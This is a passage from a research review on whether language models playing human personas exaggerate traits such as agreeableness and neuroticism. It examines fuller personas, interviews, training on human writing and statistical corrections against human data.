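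Neither reward for pleasantness nor leakage can easily explain exaggerated distress, because both should make an anxious character calmer than the prompt specifies. Yet in Nagao and colleagues' dialogues, naming the trait raised GPT-5.2's neuroticism much more than its agreeableness. This difference may partly arise because a character who is kind by default has less room to become kinder.

The models' tendency to portray typical cases explains more of the pattern than a preference for pleasant characters does. Models that played patients with "moderate" depression gave them nearly every symptom at a moderate level, as a textbook might. GPT-4o made its art students extremely neurotic, although nobody had mentioned the trait. A preference for pleasant characters would not produce that result. The anger in simulated disputes may have the same cause, if the typical written argument is angrier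 than the average real one.

Bian and colleagues provide indirect evidence that models reflect what is written about the world more than the world itself. When models invented characters for the group chats, 27% to 62% were professionals such as teachers and engineers, compared with about 10% of the world's workers. Professionals make up 52% of the occupations mentioned in a large collection of books. Farm workers and labourers are 40% of the workforce, but under 2% of the mentions and at most 6% of the models' characters. Books may similarly distort anxiety by showing anxious people calm less often than they really are, but nobody seems to have measured this.

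The evidence for thin prompts is also suggestive. *More Than Just Style* (2026) compared prompting and training as ways to give a model a preference for "Feeling" or "Thinking", opposite ends of a Myers–Briggs personality scale. In three models, prompting for Feeling produced 87% to 96% Feeling answers, and prompting for Thinking produced 2% to 9%. Training produced 54% to 83% and 30% to 41%, respectively. The models could evidently express a moderate preference, but the prompt made it extreme. However, stronger training might have done the same, and the study had no human answers for comparison. The CoMPosT study found that GPT-4 caricatured people more on general topics than on specific ones, which also suggests that thin prompts contribute.

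Preference training may still contribute to exaggerated distress. Raters reward answers that follow instructions, and if a user asks for an anxious customer, the most obviously anxious reply is the easiest to recognise as correct. Training could then make models pleasant by default but melodramatic when asked to play someone upset. No study described here tests this explanation, but it is worth testing because it would account for both errors with one cause.

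### The missing experiment

To separate these causes, a base model and its tuned version would have to play the same people, whose traits researchers had already measured. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the prompt would need to be a document it can continue, such as an interview that stops before an answer. The tuned model would receive the same document twice, once as plain text and once in the usual chat format. Each person would have two versions of the document, one that states only their trait levels and one that adds their own words.

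The explanations predict different results:

- If tuning raises agreeableness, the tuned model's characters should be more agreeable than both the real people and the base model's characters.
- If the assistant leaks into its roles, the excess should be larger in the chat format, where the model normally plays the assistant.
- If exaggerated distress comes from typical pictures in books and websites, the base model should exaggerate it too.
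- If thin prompts are to blame, the exaggeration should shrink in both models when the document includes the person's own words.
- If raters have taught models to make a requested trait obvious, only the tuned model should exaggerate it.

The researchers would have to run each document many times to measure noise separately, because erratic answers flatten the base model's slope and could hide a caricature. A model family with public checkpoints from each stage of training, such as OLMo 3, would also let them separate the effects of preference training from those of imitating example answers.

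Psych-201 comes closest to this design. Binz and colleagues gave base and tuned models the same details about each participant, including age, diagnosis and questionnaire results where available. The details barely changed how well either kind of model predicted individual choices (between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations). But the study didn't measure trait levels. Its data are public and include economic games, so researchers could already compare how often each model predicts cooperation with how often participants cooperated.

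## Whether fuller personas, human data or calibration correct it

Much of the evidence for exaggeration comes from prompts with little detail, such as "very anxious" or an age and a job. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* argues in its subtitle that a "More Detailed and Realistic Persona Profile Is All You Need". If so, crude prompting causes the exaggeration, and a full description of the person should remove it.

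Better prompts bring some averages much closer to human ones and reduce the inflated correlations between traits. But even when the prompt contains a real person's own words, agreeableness predicts the character's behaviour more strongly than it predicts real people's behaviour.

### Life stories written from real profiles

The most elaborate test of fuller personas is by Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*. They started with 290 people who had filled in the HEXACO-60 and nine shorter scales, on subjects such as trust and social anxiety. Each person then went through three steps:

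1. Claude Opus 4.6 received the person's answers and scores, some biographical facts from recorded conversations and a short description of their appearance. It turned these into a persona prompt of about 1,000 words, with examples of how the person behaves and feels.
2. A second model, usually GPT-4.1, played the person in a life story interview with 24 questions. The answers came to about 8,000 words.
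3. A third model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the story without seeing the profile and filled in the HEXACO-60 as it thought the narrator would.

The recovered scores correlated with the people's own at .750 on average, from .682 for Conscientiousness to .825 for Extraversion. Scoring the persona prompts directly gave .882, so the stories kept most of the information. Other leading models wrote the stories about as well as GPT-4.1. In a separate test, models matched each story to one of five profiles with the biographical details removed, and they chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

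Wigler and colleagues gave the questionnaire to GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast without a persona. The models' default profiles are extreme, but they can evidently play many different people.

| Trait | The three models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | 5.0 | 3.43 |
| Emotionality | 1.0–1.3 | 3.29 |
| Agreeableness | 4.4–4.8 | 3.29 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.9–5.0 | 3.69 |

The human standard deviation is about 0.6, so an Emotionality score of 1.0 is nearly four standard deviations below average. This gap is much larger than GPT-5's gap in neuroticism, but the traits differ. Emotionality includes fear of harm and the need for comfort, which a model without a persona may deny having. When the models told a life story without a persona, their Emotionality rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points, so the questionnaire accounts for part of the extreme default score.

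The personas only partly offset these defaults. Wigler and colleagues estimate that the default raised Honesty-Humility in GPT-4.1's stories by 1.78 points and that the personas lowered it by 1.41, leaving an excess of 0.37. Opus had already added 0.50 when it turned the scores into prose. If these errors are additive, as the method assumes, the narrators were almost 0.9 points too honest and modest, or about one and a half human standard deviations. The scoring model may have contributed to this, since such models can share the biases of the models they judge.

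Wigler and colleagues tested whether safety training makes models reluctant to describe unpleasant people. They had Gemma 3 27B write personas for the 15 profiles furthest from the usual defaults. A version with its safety training removed did worse than the ordinary one (.647 against .714), and much worse on Honesty-Humility (.117 against .414). They conclude that the model lacks the skill to portray such people. But the sample is tiny, and removing the training may have damaged the model in other ways.

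### Why a caricature is easy to decode

The recovery figures are correlations, which don't show whether the mean has shifted or the slope is wrong. For example, if the stories doubled every difference in Emotionality between participants, the correlation could still be 1.

Exaggeration can even improve recovery. If people's scores have a standard deviation s, the stories express the trait with slope b, and writing and scoring add random error with a standard deviation σ, the correlation is

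r = bs / √(b²s² + σ²)

With s = 0.6 and σ = 0.5, a faithful slope of 1 gives a correlation of .77. Doubling the slope raises it to .92, and halving it lowers it to .51. A researcher who chose the prompt with the highest correlation would therefore choose the one that exaggerates trait differences.

Wigler and colleagues describe the correlation of .750 as 85% of the human ceiling, because people who take a HEXACO questionnaire twice, 13 days apart, get scores that correlate at .887. That is the right ceiling for how much of a profile a story could preserve, but it doesn't show how much a realistic story should reveal. In the four earlier studies they cite, models recovered personality from real people's writing and speech with correlations of only .37 to .53.

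They caution against a direct comparison because their stories were generated to express a profile, while ordinary people have other things to talk about. The caution is fair, but that difference is also the problem with using such stories as simulations. A simulated person's profile should be about as hard to infer from their words as a real person's.

### The same people in conversation

Recordings of the participants allow a partial check. Of the 290 people, 248 had taken part in at least three conversations with strangers, each about three minutes long. Models rated both the stories and the conversations for ten features, such as warmth and vulnerability.

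In the stories, Emotionality predicted vulnerability at .744, and Agreeableness predicted warmth at .584. But the vulnerability of a person's story correlated at only .268 with how vulnerable that person seemed in conversation, the highest correlation among the ten features. For warmth, the correlation was .163. Wigler and colleagues report that nine of the ten features matched significantly, with correlations from .131 to .268. Only five of them meet the paper's own threshold of p < .005, and the other four meet only the usual .05.

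Disagreement between the raters lowers these figures somewhat, and correcting for it would raise .268 to roughly .34, which is still modest. The tasks also differ a great deal, because people have more reason to be open when telling their life story than when making small talk. Life stories written by real people might match their conversations no better. Nobody can check this, because there are no life stories from these participants or anyone else in the same population.

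The stories were also more uniform than the conversations. When software sorted the text by topic, fewer than 1% of the stories' sections fitted no topic, compared with 47.5% of what people said in conversation. One group of answers about a life challenge used phrases such as "chronic ever-present anxiety" and "a knot in my chest", and was more common among characters with high Emotionality. The persona changed what the narrators talked about, but sentence length hardly varied from one narrator to the next (a coefficient of variation of 0.075, compared with 1.066 in the conversations).

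Emotionality was more closely related to how much a story's mood varied between sections (.303) than to how negative the story was on average (.231). This counts against affective exaggeration, because emotional characters who were distressed all the time would have uniformly gloomy stories. Emotional people's mood also varied more between conversations (.170). A detailed persona can evidently produce a character with good moments as well as bad ones, at least in an interview that asks about different parts of a life.

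### Interviews in people's own words

Wigler's personas are long, but they are still trait scores rewritten as prose. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, instead used what people had said about themselves. They asked 357 students and working adults 32 questions, such as what frightens them and what they struggle with as a friend, in interviews that averaged 34 minutes. They then gave each transcript to seven models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, and had them answer the BFI-2 one statement at a time.

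GPT-4o's answers correlated with the interviewees' own scores at .41 for agreeableness and .63 for neuroticism, with average errors of 0.53 and 0.63 points. If the interviewees varied as much as a larger sample in the same study, giving everyone the average score would have produced errors of about 0.55 and 0.81. The interviews therefore reduced the error considerably for neuroticism but hardly at all for agreeableness.

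Wang and colleagues also compared the scores produced by three kinds of prompt with those of 1,559 other people. One kind contained five short sentences about a person's life, such as "I wear a lot of leather", and another contained five adjectives for a single trait. The table shows GPT-4o's average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Correlation between the two |
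|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.87 (0.69) | 2.70 (1.02) | −.36 |
| Five sentences | 3.39 (0.51) | 2.99 (0.43) | −.30 |
| Five adjectives | 3.37 (1.11) | 2.94 (0.97) | −.64 |
| Interview | 3.89 (0.62) | 3.04 (0.77) | −.30 |

Characters prompted with interviews matched the human average for agreeableness almost exactly, and the spread of their scores was closer to the human spread than with either of the other prompts. Their neuroticism scores seem too high, but that may reflect who was interviewed. The interviewees were nine years younger on average than the comparison sample, and the university participants in an earlier trial of the interview averaged 3.07 on neuroticism.

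When the adjectives in a prompt described only one trait, GPT-4o filled in the others. Its agreeable characters also tended to be calm, conscientious and open. Agreeableness and openness correlated at .71, compared with .20 in people. With interviews, that correlation fell to .14, and the correlations among the five traits averaged .31 in absolute value, close to the human .28. The design caused part of the inflation, because the adjectives ranged up to "extremely" in both directions and few real people are so extreme. Still, this is the best evidence that prompts with little detail cause some of the over-regularisation.

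Fuller prompts can also introduce new errors. GPT-4o's characters averaged 3.14 on openness, compared with 3.97 for people. The average error for matched individuals was 0.80 points, which is larger than if every character had been given the human average. The interview questions are mostly about school, work, family and friends, so GPT-4o may have portrayed people who hadn't mentioned art or ideas as uninterested in them.

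The most important result concerns behaviour at work. The interviewees had reported how often they did helpful things, such as assisting an overloaded colleague, and harmful things, such as insulting someone. The models answered the same questions in character.

| Correlation | People | GPT-4o with interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and helpful behaviour | .18 | .36 |
| Agreeableness and harmful behaviour | −.30 | −.54 |
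| Neuroticism and helpful behaviour | −.21 | −.35 |
| Neuroticism and harmful behaviour | .23 | .36 |

All four links are stronger in the simulation. Measurement error can't explain the largest gap, since correcting the human correlation of −.30 for the scales' unreliability brings it only to about −.35. All seven models overstated the link between agreeableness and helpfulness, and five of the seven overstated its link with harmful behaviour. The differences for neuroticism are smaller and only just detectable in a sample of 357.

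Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on "typical" or "idealized" knowledge, whereas human behaviour is noisier. This over-regularisation persisted even when the models were given half an hour of a real person's own words. These results come from self-reported behaviour, so they don't show whether such characters would also be too helpful when they had to act.

### Longer biographies and better authors

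Interviews cost money, so researchers would prefer the model to write the personas. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* tested DeepSeek V3 with 600 personas from each of four sources. It compared each trait's average at different ages with the averages of real people. The table gives the distance between the simulated and human age curves, so lower is better.

| Source of the personas | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | All five traits |
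|---|---|---|---|
| Census facts, expanded by the model | 34.5 | 32.2 | 70.3 |
| The same, with an instruction not to seem perfect | 29.2 | 26.5 | 63.5 |
| Stories of at least 2,000 words by the model | 27.6 | 10.0 | 51.2 |
| Fictional characters by human authors | 13.2 | 4.9 | 23.8 |

The first group of characters was too agreeable and too calm, like those in Bai and colleagues' earlier study. Telling the model to answer honestly, even if the answer was negative, helped only a little. Asking it to write like a novelist removed about 70% of the error in neuroticism but only 20% of that in agreeableness. Because stories need trouble, the novelist instructions may have given the characters more to worry about without making them less kind. The instructions also increased the error in extraversion (the distance rose from 21.1 to 30.8), although the paper says the method corrected it.

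The paper interprets the whole sequence as a scaling law, in which more detail and realism steadily bring simulated personalities closer to human ones. The last step doesn't support this, because it changes much more than the amount of detail. It uses fictional characters from Wikidata, an online database. Writers invented these characters to be interesting, often by giving them faults. A cast of heroes and villains could have roughly the right average agreeableness without resembling a human population. The model may also know the famous characters from its training data.

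None of the 600 characters in any group corresponds to a real individual, so the curves can't show whether the right people were anxious. In the study's other tests, which measured consistency, five characters took the questionnaire 300 times each. Fuller descriptions made each character's answers more consistent and made similar characters easier to tell apart. These results are useful, but a caricature would also answer consistently and be easy to tell apart from similar characters.

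### Training on human writing

Another remedy is to train the model on text by people whose traits are known. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, began with 846,304 Facebook posts and their authors' Big Five scores. They reduced each score to "high" or "low" and trained a small Llama model to write posts for either level of each trait. That model then steered another one as it wrote replies in everyday conversations. At each word, the scores that the two models gave to the possible next words were combined:

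combined score = base model's score + γ × trained model's score

A larger γ makes the trait stronger. The resulting dataset contains 100,000 short dialogues. People wrote the posts, but models wrote the situations and replies, so the dialogues are only indirectly grounded in human writing.

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on these dialogues and compared them with prompted models. The table shows scores for Llama 3 70B on a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. The last row is an estimate of how real people in the upper and lower halves of each trait would score, based on the human averages reported alongside GPT-5's default profile.

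| | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness | High neuroticism | Low neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 4.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Ten example dialogues in the prompt | 4.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Training on the dialogues | 5.0 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| People, upper or lower half | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Li and colleagues count scores nearer to 5 and 1 as better, so training does best by their measure. But it simulates people badly, because hardly anyone scores 5.0 on neuroticism. They criticise prompting for exaggerating traits, but their own method exaggerates them at least as much. Reducing the scores to two levels probably contributed, since the model never learned what a slightly anxious person writes. The example dialogues produced more ordinary scores, perhaps only because they influenced the model less.

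In the one comparison with human data, correlations between traits were closer to the human ones after training than with prompting. In the other main test, a classifier trained on the same Facebook posts identified the intended trait level in 80% of the small trained model's posts and 59% of GPT-4o-mini's. This shows that the trait was recognisable in the way it is on Facebook, but not that its strength was right.

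*FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) replaces the two levels with a continuous scale from 0 to 100 for each trait. A small network converts the five numbers into a sequence of vectors, which go before the conversation and act as a prompt without words. Cho and colleagues trained the network on about 30,000 examples from *BIG5-CHAT* and 16,000 real Reddit comments by people with known trait scores.

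They also trained it on questionnaires, and here the method builds in the very fault that it might have cured. Nobody has answered a questionnaire for every possible profile, so a formula supplies the answers. For a target level p between 0 and 1 and a scale from 1 to 5, the answers are

positively keyed statement: 1 + 4p, rounded
reverse-keyed statement: 5 − 4p, rounded

A character with a neuroticism of 75 out of 100 therefore learns to answer 4 to every statement about worry, sadness or temper, and 2 to every reversed one. A real person with the same score might worry constantly and almost never lose their temper. *The Average Patient* found the same evenness in simulated depression, where it made patients seem too ill.

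The method depended on the questionnaire training. Judges who had to say which of two characters was higher on a trait were right 75% of the time with the training and 51% without it, about the same as guessing. On questionnaires that the model had not seen in training, its scores were within about 9 to 12 points of the target, compared with 29 points for always choosing the middle answer. The target scores therefore control quite precisely what characters report about themselves, but the dialogue test checks only which of two characters has more of the trait.

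Cho and colleagues also asked human raters how natural the dialogues seemed, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Correct judgements of who is higher | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Trait scores in an ordinary prompt | 73% | 74 |
| Steering the model's activations | 79% | 20 |
| *FATE-5* | 79% | 68 |

Traits can be easy to recognise even in unrealistic dialogue. Activation steering made the traits as recognisable as *FATE-5* did, but it made the dialogues sound very unrealistic. *FATE-5* produced much more realistic dialogues, but its advantage over an ordinary prompt in recognisability could be due to chance, with only about 200 judgements per method. The raters saw no dialogues between real people for comparison.

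The second stage of training rewards replies for being natural and for matching the target profile, as estimated by another Llama model. The characters therefore absorb that judge's errors. If the judge underestimates anxiety, the model being trained has to show too much of it to earn the reward, and if the judge overestimates anxiety, the model learns to show too little.

These methods differ mainly in how much their evaluations could reveal about exaggeration.

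| Method | Compared with the same people? | Other evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Life stories from profiles | Yes, on the order of scores and on conversation | Whether models could match stories to profiles |
| Structured interviews | Yes, on traits and reported behaviour | Averages and spread in a different sample |
| Longer biographies | No | Average traits at each age |
| *BIG5-CHAT* | No | Extreme scores, recognisable traits, correlations between traits |
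| *FATE-5* | No | Match to assigned scores, recognisable traits, naturalness |

### A correction fitted on real people

If a model's errors are regular, a researcher could leave the model alone and adjust its scores. This requires matched data, meaning real people with known traits and simulations of the same people in the same task. In the invented example from the first section, people's expressed level of a trait followed 3.0 + 0.4(z − 3), where z is their trait level, and the model's followed 2.8 + 0.8(z − 3). The model's slope is twice the human one, so the correction has to halve its scores and then restore the average:

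corrected score = 1.6 + 0.5 × model's score

| Trait level z | Model | Corrected | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

A correction with two numbers fixes both the mean shift and the slope at every level of the trait, but it doesn't fix the lack of variety among characters with the same trait level. In the example, the standard deviation around the line was 0.7 for people and 0.1 for the model, and the correction halves the model's to 0.05. The total variance was 0.65 for both people and characters before the correction. The correction lowers it to 0.16 for the characters, so their overall spread no longer matches people's.

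The correction removes nearly all the exceptions, the anxious people who come across as calm. At z = 5, about 13% of real people would express a level below 3, the middle of the scale, but practically none of the characters do after the correction.

Real data have the same limitation. When a researcher fits a straight line to predict people's scores from simulated ones, the predictions retain only a fraction r² of the variance in the human scores, where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. With GPT-4o and the structured interviews, that would be 17% for agreeableness and 40% for neuroticism. Adding random noise could restore the total variance, but it would assign exceptions to people at random, so it could not recover a particular generous person's stubbornness about money.

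A correction may also fail in a new task. Suppose a team fits the one above on complaints about late parcels, then simulates people asking about opening hours. Even very anxious people's messages might score only 2.7 there. If the model's messages for them still score 4.4, the correction lowers that to 3.8, which is better but still more than a point too high. In a third task, the model's messages for these people might already have an accurate score of 3.8, which the correction would wrongly lower to 3.5.

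A correction fitted on one task may not work on another, because the direction of the error seems to depend on the task. Models look too calm on most questionnaires, but Kwon and colleagues found them too angry in disputes. A correction fitted on questionnaires would raise their negative emotion and so increase the error in disputes.

Adjusting scores also leaves the text as it was, so a melodramatic complaint stays melodramatic after its rating falls from 4.4 to 3.8. To change the text, the researcher has to adjust the trait level in the prompt. In the example, the level to request is

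3.25 + 0.5(z − 3)

The model would play a person at level 5 as a 4.25 and a person at level 1 as a 2.25, and both portrayals would then match the human level. Qualifiers such as "very" and "extremely" are too coarse for such settings. This may be the best use for the kind of continuous control *FATE-5* offers, if researchers choose the settings by comparison with people. Such control would not restore the missing exceptions either.

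Fitting a line for each new task doesn't have to take much data. With the human variation in the example, 100 people whose trait levels have a standard deviation of 1 would be enough to estimate the slope to within about 0.14, with 95% confidence. That is precise enough to distinguish a human slope of 0.4 from a model's slope of 0.8. Learning which people make exceptions, and when, would take many more people and repeated observations of each.
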